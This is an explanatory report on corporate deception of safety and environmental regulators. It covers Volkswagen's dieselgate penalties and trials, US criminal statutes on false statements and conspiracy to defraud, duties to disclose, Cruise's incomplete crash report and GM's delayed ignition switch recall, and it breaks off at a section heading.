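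Volkswagen agreed to pay another $1.5 billion in civil penalties, including $1.45 billion to settle claims by the EPA and US Customs. The other $50 million settled a claim that it had financed the cars through loans that later backed securities sold to federally insured banks. These penalties were in addition to settlements announced in 2016, worth $14.7 billion for the 2.0-liter cars and $1 billion for the 3.0-liter ones. Volkswagen therefore paid far more to repair the damage and compensate customers than it did in fines and penalties. The company also accepted three years of probation and at least three years of oversight by a compliance monitor.

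### The cases that followed

In Germany, criminal trials were still under way in late 2026, more than 11 years after the scandal broke. A Braunschweig court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud in May 2025 (Fortune, *Former Volkswagen managers convicted dieselgate emissions cheating*, 2025), but their convictions are not yet final. A fifth trial was due to open there on November 24, 2026, with hearings scheduled until December 2028 (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *VW-Dieselaffäre*). Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reports six defendants. Prosecutors accuse them of failing to stop the production and sale of cars that they knew had an illegal device. The court puts the number of cars at more than nine million.

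English courts have had to decide what counts as a "defeat device". In an earlier case brought by 86,000 motorists, a judge ruled that Volkswagen's software was unlawful, according to Just Auto's *UK court rules Volkswagen cheated emissions tests*. In July 2026 the High Court considered claims by about 1.6 million people against a wider group of carmakers. It held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it (*Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation*, 2026). Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough.

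Under that definition, only three of the 20 sample vehicles had prohibited devices, according to the claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026). They say that British law now differs significantly from the law in much of Europe. Under a broader definition, the High Court would have found more defeat devices, including some in cars from each of the main manufacturers. The ruling still covers what Volkswagen did, but it gives carmakers more room to weaken emissions controls in conditions such as cold weather, if the software is not designed to target the emissions test.

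In January 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered US prosecutors to drop criminal charges over a different kind of defeat device, which people sell to owners who want to disable the emissions controls on their diesel vehicles, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The order affected more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations. Two months earlier, President Trump had pardoned a Wyoming mechanic convicted of disabling such controls.

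The Justice Department adopted the argument that tampering with a vehicle's diagnostic software is only a civil offense because the Clean Air Act does not require anyone to maintain that software. Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed. In March 2026 a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts, a seller of aftermarket parts, and canceled its unpaid fines, according to the company's lawyers at Sidley (2026). The government can still seek civil penalties, Guillén (2026) reported in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*.

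The Justice Department's public announcement covers tampering with onboard diagnostic devices, according to DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026). Prosecutors could still charge a carmaker that lied in an EPA application with conspiracy to defraud the United States, because that charge does not depend on the disputed argument about software. The change still matters for air quality, since the EPA estimated in 2020 that owners had removed emissions controls from about 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in a decade, close to the number of cars Volkswagen had sold with cheating software in the United States.

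### Testing cars on the road

A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it might test their vehicles beyond the published schedules, under conditions drivers could reasonably meet in normal use. It did not say what those tests would be, which makes software that looks for a known test pattern much less useful for cheating.

The European Union went further by requiring new car models, from September 2017, to pass an emissions test on public roads with portable equipment, as well as the laboratory test. Officials had been preparing the road test before the scandal because European diesels' road emissions had long exceeded their laboratory results. The change filled a large gap in the law. In the English case, both sides agreed that the cars, built between 2012 and 2017, did not have to meet the laboratory limits on the road.

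The European road test at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, to allow for measurement error and the difficulty of adapting designs. The test is valid only within set ranges of conditions such as temperature and altitude, so a manufacturer can still learn when a test will not count. But traffic, weather and the driver vary on every trip, which makes a valid road test much harder for software to recognize than the fixed schedule of a laboratory test.

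Volkswagen's 2017 civil settlement required it to test its own cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating. These tests are useful, but Volkswagen is again measuring its own emissions, so regulators still need to run their own tests.

Regulators learned little by asking about the 3.0-liter cars. The West Virginia researchers had not tested a Volkswagen with that engine. In January 2015 CARB, already suspicious of the cars with smaller engines, refused to approve the 2016 3.0-liter models until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. On March 24 Audi employees assured CARB that they did not, although the cars had a defeat device, and CARB approved them the next day.

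In November 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in its 3.0-liter cars as well. The company denied it the same day. Less than three weeks later, Audi representatives admitted that the cars had at least three undisclosed control devices. When the EPA pressed them, they admitted that one was a defeat device. In July 2016 they conceded that parts of two of the undisclosed devices met the definition of a defeat device.

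Reporting rules had required Volkswagen to disclose the software since its first application for these cars, but the company signed false applications year after year. The rules later helped prosecutors prove a crime, but road tests, not the rules, gave the EPA reason to suspect one. Researchers could run those tests without Volkswagen's cooperation because the cars were already on sale.

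## Which US laws make it a crime to lie to a regulator?

Two general laws make it a crime to deceive any federal agency. Section 371 of the criminal code, which prosecutors used against both Boeing and Volkswagen, punishes people who agree to obstruct an agency by deceit. Section 1001, the false-statement statute, punishes individual lies and some concealment. Narrower laws cover particular industries, such as the Clean Air Act's ban on false emissions filings. Prosecutors sometimes prefer wire fraud, which carries a much longer sentence, but Supreme Court rulings have made it hard to use when a company has deceived only a regulator.

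Prosecutors routinely use both general laws. In fiscal year 2026, up to March, they won 366 convictions under Section 371, according to *Conspiracy to commit offense or to defraud United States*, a page from TRAC, which tracks federal enforcement. They won 190 under Section 1001, according to TRAC's *Statements or entries generally*. These figures do not show how many cases involved regulated companies.

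### Conspiracy to defraud the United States

People break Section 371 if they conspire to commit another federal crime, or if they conspire to defraud the United States or one of its agencies "in any manner or for any purpose", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Conspiracy to commit offense or to defraud United States* (2022). Lawyers call the part about defrauding the government the defraud clause. To convict someone under it, prosecutors must prove that:

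- at least two people agreed on a scheme;
- the scheme relied on deceit or other dishonest means;
- its purpose was to obstruct a lawful function of the government; and
- at least one of them did something to advance it, which lawyers call an overt act.

Each defendant must also have joined knowingly and with intent to defraud.

The Supreme Court held in *Haas v. Henkel* (1910) that a scheme can defraud the government without costing it money, rejecting an argument that defendants had made early on. Prosecutors in that case had accused a Department of Agriculture statistician of plotting to leak cotton crop reports to speculators before publication.

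Prosecutors later tried to extend that ruling. Thirteen people had printed handbills urging men to refuse to register for military service, and the government argued that this defrauded the United States by obstructing the draft. In *Hammerschmidt et al. v. United States* (1924), Chief Justice William Howard Taft agreed that the clause covers more than cheating the government out of money or property. It also covers interfering with the government's lawful work "by deceit, craft or trickery". But the Supreme Court overturned the convictions because the defendants had defied the draft openly.

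Obstructing an agency is fraud only if it involves dishonesty. A company that gives an agency doctored test results has defrauded it, even if the agency loses no money. Openly refusing to hand over the results may break other laws, but it is not fraud.

### The charge against Boeing

In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty under Section 371, but the deal never took effect. The Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) sets out what the charge required.

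Prosecutors had to show that Boeing, through its employees, made an agreement to defraud the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG). The involvement of two pilots mattered because one person cannot conspire alone. The messages that Boeing and the prosecutors published contain no explicit plan to deceive anyone, so without Boeing's admission, the government would probably have had to ask jurors to infer an agreement from what the two men did afterwards.

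The deceit was letting the AEG rely on an outdated description of MCAS, and the government function was the AEG's evaluation of that system.

The Department of Justice cited as overt acts the "Delete MCAS" email of January 2017 and the email six months later that sent the finished report to airlines. An overt act does not have to be a lie, or even improper in itself, as the later email shows, as long as it helps the scheme along.

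The FAA lost no money. Boeing's $243.6 million gain mattered only for the fine, because a court can fine a company up to twice what it gained from a crime. That raised Boeing's maximum fine from the ordinary $500,000 to $487.2 million. The charge left any compensation for the families of the dead from the criminal case to the judge's discretion, and it did not allow the government to confiscate Boeing's gains.

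### The false-statement statute

A single employee who tells one lie can violate Section 1001, because the law does not require a conspiracy. It prohibits concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme, making a materially false statement, and using a document that one knows contains such a statement. Volkswagen's hidden software, false explanations and false applications arguably fit all three, although the company pleaded guilty under other laws.

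For a false statement or document, prosecutors must prove the following, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual*:

- the defendant made the statement or used the document;
- it was false or fraudulent;
- it was material;
- the defendant acted knowingly and willfully; and
- it concerned a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction.

The statement can be spoken or written, sworn or unsworn, and required by law or voluntary. If an official phones a manufacturer with an informal question that it has no legal duty to answer, the company can decline, but an employee's knowing lie about something material can be a felony. One witness's testimony can be enough to prove the lie. For concealment, prosecutors must also prove a legal duty to disclose.

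Courts also read "jurisdiction" broadly, to cover anything an agency has authority to investigate, even if the agency cannot make a binding decision about it. The main exceptions are statements a party to a court case makes to the judge, and some statements to Congress. Prosecuting lies to state officials about purely state matters requires a state law, and some of the new state AI laws include bans on false statements.

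Prosecutors could have tried charging Forkner, the chief technical pilot, under Section 1001 in the Boeing case. He made a written statement to a federal official that was plainly capable of influencing a decision the official had to make. It would have been harder to prove that the statement was false. Forkner wrote that MCAS operated "way outside" the normal operating envelope, and a defense lawyer could have argued that this was a defensible opinion, since the software still activated only at a high angle of attack. Prosecutors could instead point to the whole course of conduct under Section 371, including the failure to correct what Boeing had told the AEG in 2015.

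### Laws for particular industries

The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to knowingly put a false material statement in a document that the Act requires, or to leave material information out of one. It also punishes people who knowingly fail to file a required report or tamper with required monitoring equipment. Unlike Section 1001, the Act does not require prosecutors to prove willfulness, and it explicitly bans omissions. But the maximum prison term is only two years, or four for a repeat offender, according to the EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Clean Air Act*.

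The EPA can require a company to answer questions by sending it a formal request for information. In a request to Limetree Bay, a refinery operator in the US Virgin Islands, the EPA (2021) warned that anyone who knowingly gave false material information, omitted material information or failed to respond could face criminal penalties. So a company may be free to stay quiet about a problem until the agency asks.

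Prosecutors often combine these laws. IAV, a German engineering firm with a minor role in Volkswagen's scheme, pleaded guilty to one Section 371 count of conspiring to defraud the EPA, commit wire fraud and break the Clean Air Act's ban on false filings. The firm paid $35 million under its *Plea Agreement* with the Justice Department, because both sides accepted that it could not afford the minimum fine that sentencing guidelines suggested.

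Lies about car defects can bring a much longer sentence. The U.S. Code's *Criminal Penalties* provision for vehicle safety sets a maximum of 15 years for someone who breaks Section 1001 in connection with required reports to the Department of Transportation. The person must have specifically intended to mislead the Secretary of Transportation about a defect that has already killed or seriously injured someone. The law spares people who correct a false report within a reasonable time, if they did not know when they made it that it would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury. The Justice Department can bring the charge only if the Secretary asks for it.

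### Why wire fraud rarely fits

Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using electronic communication such as phone calls or email. Almost any modern business deception involves an email. The charge appeals to prosecutors because the maximum sentence is 20 years, compared with five under Sections 371 and 1001, and because one person can commit the crime alone.

The money or property requirement is hard to meet when the victim is a regulator. The Supreme Court held in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) that a person who tricks the government into granting a gaming license has not taken its property, because issuing licenses is an exercise of regulatory power. The same reasoning applies to an aircraft's training requirements or a car's emissions certificate.

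Prosecutors had a possible way around this. For decades, some courts accepted that depriving a victim of information it needed to make economic decisions could be fraud, because it violated the victim's "right to control" its assets. The Supreme Court ended that theory in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023). Louis Ciminelli, a Buffalo builder, had helped rig the bidding for a $750 million development project run by a state-linked nonprofit. Prosecutors argued that the nonprofit had lost valuable economic information. The Court unanimously rejected this because such information is not traditionally property, and warned that otherwise "almost any deceptive act could be criminal". A regulator that never sees a bad test result has also lost information, so it would be at least as hard to call it a victim of wire fraud.

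Two years later, the Court sided with prosecutors in a different kind of case. Stamatios Kousisis's company had won contracts to paint a Philadelphia bridge and railway station by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed paperwork along. The state transportation department was satisfied with the painting, and the company made more than $20 million in gross profit. In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), the Court upheld the convictions, ruling that a person who lies to get someone's money commits wire fraud even if the victim receives something of equal value.

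But the Court stressed that the scheme must aim at money or property, and that tricking the government into a regulatory decision is still not enough. It added that Sections 371 and 1001 reach lies that the wire fraud statute does not, because neither section requires the lie to aim at money or property.

After these rulings, prosecutors charging wire fraud must look for a victim who paid, such as an agency that bought something from the company, as in *Kousisis*, or the company's customers. Volkswagen's customers paid for diesels marketed as clean that were not, and the company could not have defended itself by showing that the cars were otherwise worth the price. Boeing's case is harder because, although airlines paid for the MAX, the two pilots wanted a particular training decision from the AEG. A defendant could argue that the airlines' money was only a byproduct of that deception, which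 would not be enough. The government would answer that Boeing wanted Level B training because it helped to sell aircraft.

Prosecutors must also show that the lie was material to the person who paid. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that the Supreme Court has not settled how important a lie must be to count as material. It may be enough that a reasonable person would have cared, or the lie may have to go to the essence of the bargain.

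### Is the defraud clause too broad?

The wire-fraud rulings strengthen an old objection to Section 371. In *Ciminelli*, the Court relied on the common meaning of "to defraud", which is to wrong someone in their property rights, yet the same word in Section 371 covers deception that takes no money or property from the government. The Court declined to extend that broader meaning to a related law in *United States v. Cohn*, a case about a person who had wrongfully obtained duty-free goods.

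The clause can also punish conduct that no other law makes criminal. If two managers conspire to commit a misdemeanor, Section 371 limits their sentence to the maximum for that misdemeanor, but the maximum is five years if prosecutors can show that they conspired to defraud an agency. The Justice Department's *Government Instrumentality*, a page of its archived prosecutors' manual, extends fraud to cases where the only injury is to the government's "pride and integrity".

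One reply is that Congress accepted the courts' broad reading. When it revised the law in 1948, it added the words "or any agency thereof", and the official note, quoting *Haas*, explained that this reflected how courts had interpreted the law. This is decent evidence that Congress knew about the broad reading and left it alone. But the new words concern which parts of the government a person can defraud, not what counts as fraud.

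Besides requiring dishonesty, courts have insisted that defendants know what they are accused of doing wrong. In *United States v. Minarik* (1989), an appeals court reversed a conviction because prosecutors had used the defraud clause in a way that caused "great confusion" about which conduct was illegal. Later courts have mostly declined to extend that ruling, and many allow prosecutors to charge both parts of Section 371 together, according to the Justice Department manual's page *18 U.S.C. § 371*.

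*United States v. Licciardi* (1994) may matter more to companies. The defendant had cheated another party and may have impaired a federal agency's work in the process, but the government had no evidence of an intent to defraud the United States. The appeals court held that, without that intent, harming an agency's work as a side effect of cheating someone else is not a conspiracy to defraud the United States.

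Boeing and Volkswagen would have struggled to rely on any of these limits. Each needed a decision from an agency and admitted deceiving that agency to get it. Their conduct was much closer to the crop-report case than to a lie that merely offended the government.

### The laws compared

The prison terms below are maximums for individuals. A company can generally be fined up to $500,000 for each of these crimes, or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater.

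| Law | Conduct covered | Required state of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States, 18 U.S.C. 371 | Agreeing to obstruct an agency's lawful work by deceit, plus an overt act | Knowingly joining, with intent to defraud the government | 5 years |
| False statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Material lies, false documents and some concealment in federal matters | Knowing and willful | 5 years in ordinary cases |
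| Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7413(c)(2) | False or missing material information in required documents, failure to report, tampering with monitors | Knowing | 2 years, doubled for a repeat offense |
| Vehicle safety, 49 U.S.C. 30170 | Breaking Section 1001 in required reports about defects that have killed or seriously injured someone | Knowing and willful, with specific intent to mislead the Secretary of Transportation | 15 years |
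| Wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1343 | Using electronic communication in a scheme to get money or property by material deception | Intent to defraud | 20 years in ordinary cases |

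## When do silence, half-truths and telling only one office break the law?

Silence about a hazard is usually lawful unless a specific rule requires the company to speak. Half-truths are harder to judge. A company that tells one office of an agency the truth is not necessarily protected if it misleads another office. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise accepted a criminal charge over a report to NHTSA, although the agency already had a video showing what the report left out.

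### Silence needs a duty to speak

The leading case on silence under Section 1001, the false-statement statute, arose from a golf trip to Scotland. David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property. In 2002 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff invited him on the trip, travelling by chartered jet. Safavian asked the agency's ethics lawyers whether he could accept the flight, and wrote that his host had "no business before GSA". He did not mention that he had been helping Abramoff with inquiries about two GSA properties.

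A jury convicted Safavian of concealing that help from the ethics officer and later from a GSA investigator. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed those convictions. A concealment charge requires a legal duty to disclose, and the government could not show that Safavian had one. It relied on general ethics standards for federal employees, which the judges found too vague for anyone to know which facts to report. Because people must have fair notice of what is criminal, the duty has to come from "specific requirements for disclosure of specific information".

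The government also argued that anyone who starts answering an official's questions must disclose every relevant fact. The judges rejected this too. Lawyers commonly advise clients to answer truthfully without volunteering anything, and the court did not think the statute made people choose "between saying everything and saying nothing".

A duty to disclose can come from a federal statute, a regulation or a government form, according to the jury instructions in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Moore* (2006). LaZanda Moore had hidden a family relationship from the city of Milwaukee, which was spending federal housing money. Forms matter to companies because agencies use them to collect much of their safety information. By adding a question to a form, an agency can make it a crime to hide something that companies could previously keep to themselves.

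The trial judge had also told jurors that any knowing omission designed to deceive was enough for concealment. The appeals court considered this a mistake, because Section 1001 requires a trick, scheme or device.

After the ruling, prosecutors retried Safavian on a new indictment and won a conviction, according to the lawyers Nitz and Damrau. But other courts have followed the ruling's reasoning. In *United States v. White Eagle*, a different appeals court reversed the concealment conviction of a government employee who had failed to disclose a fraud.

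A 2019 ruling shows the limits of this protection. Gregory Craig, a Washington lawyer whose firm had written a report for the government of Ukraine, answered questions from the Justice Department unit that registers foreign agents. Prosecutors charged him with concealing facts from the unit, and he asked the court to dismiss the case, citing Safavian's. The judge refused in *USA vs Gregory Craig* because the unit had asked its questions to decide whether Craig had to register, and he had answered to persuade it that he did not. A jury later acquitted him.

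A company applying for a certificate looks more like Craig than like an employee asking for ethics advice, because it wants the agency to decide in its favor. The same can be true of a company that reports its own misconduct in the hope of leniency. *Less Isn't Always More* (Ammons and Burton, 2019) examines that situation in light of the two cases.

### True statements that mislead

Patrick Thompson borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, the first for $110,000. The bank failed, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over its debts. When Thompson received a bill for about $269,000, including interest, he disputed it by phone and said he had borrowed $110,000. That was true of the first loan, but it left out the other two.

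A jury convicted Thompson under Section 1014, which bans false statements meant to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. The appeals court upheld the verdict because his statements were at least misleading. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in *Thompson v. United States* (2025), holding that Section 1014 covers only false statements. One of its examples was a doctor who misleads a patient by truthfully saying "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died.

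The ruling protects clever wording less than it might seem, because context helps determine whether a statement is false. Thompson's own lawyers conceded that his words would have been false if he had been answering the question "did you borrow $269,000?" Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of a child who eats all 12 cookies on a plate and, when asked whether she ate them all, says, "I ate three." In context, she is claiming to have eaten only three, which is false. The Court sent Thompson's case back for the appeals court to decide whether a reasonable jury could have found his statements false. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the jury had already answered that question.

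*Thompson* concerned Section 1014, and it is unclear how far it applies to Section 1001. Section 1001 bans "fraudulent" statements as well as false ones, and separately bans concealment, so prosecutors can argue that it covers more. The law firm Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability* nevertheless suggests that *Thompson* could affect cases under similar statutes. Defendants in Washington already had a strong argument, because the D.C. Circuit had described literal truth as a complete defense to the false-statement charges against Safavian.

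Literal truth is a weaker defense once an agency has opened a formal proceeding than it is in routine correspondence. The federal law against obstructing such proceedings expressly covers making misleading statements or withholding information with an improper purpose. The judges in Safavian's case therefore thought that literal truth might not be a complete defense to obstruction.

### Half-truths and pure omissions

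Securities law distinguishes more sharply between half-truths and silence. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation stored fuel oil that typically contained about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

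In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, in which a speaker says nothing in circumstances that give the silence no special meaning. The rule, a securities regulation, bans untrue statements and omissions that make a company's statements misleading. Moab, an investor, had argued that Macquarie broke a separate requirement to report known trends likely to affect its business, and that this was enough for a fraud claim. Under the ruling, an investor has to identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading.

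*Macquarie* was a civil suit by an investor, so it does not decide what companies must tell safety regulators. Its definitions are helpful, but the rules differ. Rule 10b-5(b) expressly requires companies to complete a half-truth. Section 1001 has no such wording, and the judges in Safavian's case refused to read a general duty of that kind into it. A specific duty to disclose also matters more under Section 1001, where it can make deliberate concealment a crime. In *Macquarie*, breaking such a duty was not enough for a private fraud claim, although the Securities and Exchange Commission could still enforce its own disclosure rule.

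### When one office knows

Courts seem to have said little about which officials' knowledge counts as the agency's knowledge. Some FAA officials knew about MCAS's wider range, but prosecutors avoided the question by charging Boeing with obstructing the work of an FAA group that did not know. Because an agency acts through particular officials, deceiving those who make a decision can obstruct its work even if their colleagues know the truth. Boeing admitted the charge, so no trial tested this approach.

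Safavian's later appeal supports the same conclusion for false statements. After his retrial, he argued that one of his lies to an FBI agent was not material because the agent already knew from the case file that it was untrue. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument, because a statement only has to be capable of influencing an agency to be material. Since a lie can be material even when the official who hears it knows the truth, it should hardly help a company to show that someone in another office knew it.

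But telling one office can be useful evidence of a company's intent. A manager who has briefed an agency's engineers can plausibly say that nobody was trying to hide the problem, especially if the manager had reason to expect the engineers to pass it on. The argument is much weaker if the manager knew that another office was relying on outdated information, as Boeing's two pilots did.

A company might also argue that a hazard was not material because the agency knew of it and approved the product anyway. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about civil fraud in government payments, the Supreme Court said it is very strong evidence that a requirement is not material if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing that the claimant broke the requirement. A manufacturer could apply the same reasoning to product approvals, most persuasively if the officials who approved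 the product were the ones who knew of the hazard.

### What does a company know?

Knowledge can be scattered inside companies too. An employee may sign a report without knowing about a hazard that the company's engineers have found, and those engineers may never see the report. Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, a court adds together what different employees know and treats the total as the company's knowledge.

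The best-known example is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, and others knew the remaining parts, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court upheld the bank's conviction. It reasoned that companies divide work among employees and should not be able to escape responsibility by dividing up knowledge too.

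Critics object that this can make a company guilty when none of its employees did anything wrong. *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), by the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, argues that others had read too much into the case, and that it was about willful blindness, or deliberately avoiding the truth.

The D.C. Circuit was also skeptical in a 2010 civil fraud case against SAIC, a contractor that had allegedly hidden conflicts of interest while advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The court threw out the verdict partly because the jury could have found that SAIC knew its claims were false by combining facts that different employees knew innocently, even if no single employee knew the claims were false.

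The critics are most persuasive about intent. Combining what several employees knew may show that the company knew a fact, but it does not show an intent to deceive if each of them meant no harm. Even in the bank's case, jurors had to find that the bank broke the law willfully, which they could infer from its flagrant indifference to its reporting duties. The doctrine is therefore more useful to a regulator seeking a penalty for a missing report than to a prosecutor who must prove an intent to mislead.

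### The Cruise robotaxi crash

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath the car.

An NHTSA standing order required Cruise to report such a crash within one day. The form required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". In its October 3 report, Cruise described the collision but not the dragging.

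Cruise employees had held a video call with NHTSA that morning. They did not mention the dragging either, because they planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". But the internet connection was poor, and the employee playing it paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Cruise sent NHTSA a full copy the same day. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the civil case, the agency received the video before the report.

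Cruise's ten-day report repeated the original account and said there were no updates. The company first described the dragging in a report on November 3, after its majority owner, General Motors, urged it to do so.

#### What the company's investigation found

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. They found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, had learned of the dragging before the October 3 meetings with officials, according to the report Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators.

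The paralegal who drafted the one-day report said he had not known about the dragging. Combining what different employees knew would solve that problem for the government, but it may not have been necessary, because Cruise's deputy general counsel, who had to approve the report, had discussed the dragging while preparing for the NHTSA call. For the ten-day report, Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether anything had changed. He asked colleagues for updates, received a reply about the pedestrian's medical condition and filed the report without a lawyer's review.

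Some employees told the investigators that they thought the form covered only the collision itself. The investigators found this hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details".

Cruise had been more open with other officials. On October 3 it showed the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transit agencies and discussed the dragging with them. Employees cited this as evidence of good faith. But the morning after the crash, Cruise's head of government affairs had sent the director of the California Department of Motor Vehicles a summary that left out the dragging. The department complained that it had learned about the dragging only from another agency, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

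Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude toward officials and a fixation on correcting reports that Cruise's car had caused the accident. The firm had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and files, but it was working for the companies under scrutiny and did not interview the regulators.

#### The penalties

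In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and to report regularly on its operations for at least two years. The company also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

Two months later Cruise accepted a deferred prosecution agreement for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. The three-year agreement included a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors took into account that Cruise had cooperated, published its investigators' findings and parted with the employees it held responsible.

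Cruise's admission of intent is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier. The admission deserves more weight because Cruise accepted criminal responsibility. But a company may settle to avoid the risk of a trial, so a jury might not have found the same intent.

Cruise received both penalties despite the video. NHTSA had required a written account, and an official reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second movement. The $2 million total was small for a company backed by General Motors, and losing its California permit probably hurt Cruise more. GM (2024) announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and resources needed to expand it.

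### From lawful silence to crime

Suppose the manufacturer whose brake fails two of ten tests is in an industry with no general duty to report defects. The examples below range from lawful silence to serious crime. The company's legal position can worsen even if its behavior stays the same, because an agency may introduce a reporting rule or open an investigation.

| What the company does | Example | Likely legal position |
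|---|---|---|
| Stays silent with no duty to speak | It keeps the results in its files, and nobody asks for them | Lawful |
| Declines an informal request | An official phones to ask about the tests, and the company refuses to comment | Lawful, but the agency may follow up with a formal demand |
| Answers truthfully without volunteering more | Asked when the tests took place, it gives only the dates | Generally lawful, but riskier during a formal investigation |
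| Breaks a reporting rule by mistake | A new rule requires all results, and an employee carelessly misses the deadline | Usually a civil matter |
| Makes a true but misleading statement | It volunteers that the brake "passed eight tests" | Unclear; possibly a crime if the statement is false in context or meant to obstruct an investigation |
| Deliberately omits a required fact | A form asks for every result, and it lists only the eight passes | Probably a crime, as with Cruise's report |
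| Tells one office and deceives another | It tells the agency's engineers about the failures but assures the licensing office that there were none | A crime if the deception is deliberate |
| Agrees on a lie | Two managers decide to report ten passes, and one sends the report | A crime under both Section 1001 and Section 371 |

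## When must a company report a hazard without being asked?

Carmakers have an affirmative reporting duty, a legal duty to tell a regulator something without being asked, usually by a deadline. They must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists. General Motors (GM) took about 20 months to report an ignition switch that could disable air bags, but it filed the report five working days after its executives formally decided to recall the cars.

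### The five-day rule

A defect is safety-related if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. A company that reports one must then carry out a recall, notifying owners and repairing the vehicles for free.

Manufacturers have long complained that five days is too short. In 1971 the truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days, citing the information it had to supply, as the NHTSA official Robert Carter noted in *FMVSR Interpretation* (1971). But the first report only has to identify the company and the vehicles and describe the defect. The company can supply the rest as it learns it.

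The deadline is weak because its start normally depends on the company's own judgment. The five days run from when a defect "has been determined to be safety related", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*. A carmaker may have years of complaints, lawsuits and test results, but the clock does not clearly start until someone with authority concludes that this evidence adds up to a safety defect.

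The rule's one limit on this freedom is that NHTSA can determine for itself that a defect exists. The agency has also long argued that the duty to report applies once a company *should* have determined that a defect existed, and a federal court supported that view in a 1983 case against GM. But to prove that, NHTSA has to reconstruct what the company knew, usually from the company's own files.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

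At GM, only a committee of three vice presidents could decide on a recall, after a series of lower-level meetings. Both GM and NHTSA understood that no employee could report a safety defect without the committee's decision, according to the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). GM admitted the facts in that statement when it settled the criminal case.

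#### What GM knew

GM had specified a minimum force for turning the ignition key out of the "run" position. The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch did not meet this requirement. Fixing it risked delay and extra cost. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to proceed. GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion, first sold in 2002, and then in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars.

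A driver's knee could knock the key out of position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, along with the power steering and power brakes. The module that controlled the air bags also lost power, so they might not inflate in a crash.

GM at first treated the problem as an inconvenience. In 2005 it rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, and told a newspaper that it did not consider the moving key a safety issue. That year it sent dealers a bulletin about the problem, but a manager left out the word "stall" to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Only about 430 customers received the key insert that the bulletin recommended.

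In April 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger ignition switch for new cars but kept the old part number. Nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them, which later confused GM's investigators.

Drivers and passengers had been dying in these cars since 2004. In February 2007 a Wisconsin police officer, reporting on a crash that killed two teenagers, wrote that the ignition appeared to have been in the accessory position, "preventing the airbags from deploying". Indiana University researchers reached the same conclusion two months later. That spring NHTSA asked GM about the high number of air-bag complaints in Cobalts and Ions. GM's investigators put the issue on the agenda for the first stage of the recall process, then did nothing more about it for years.

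#### Twenty months of delay

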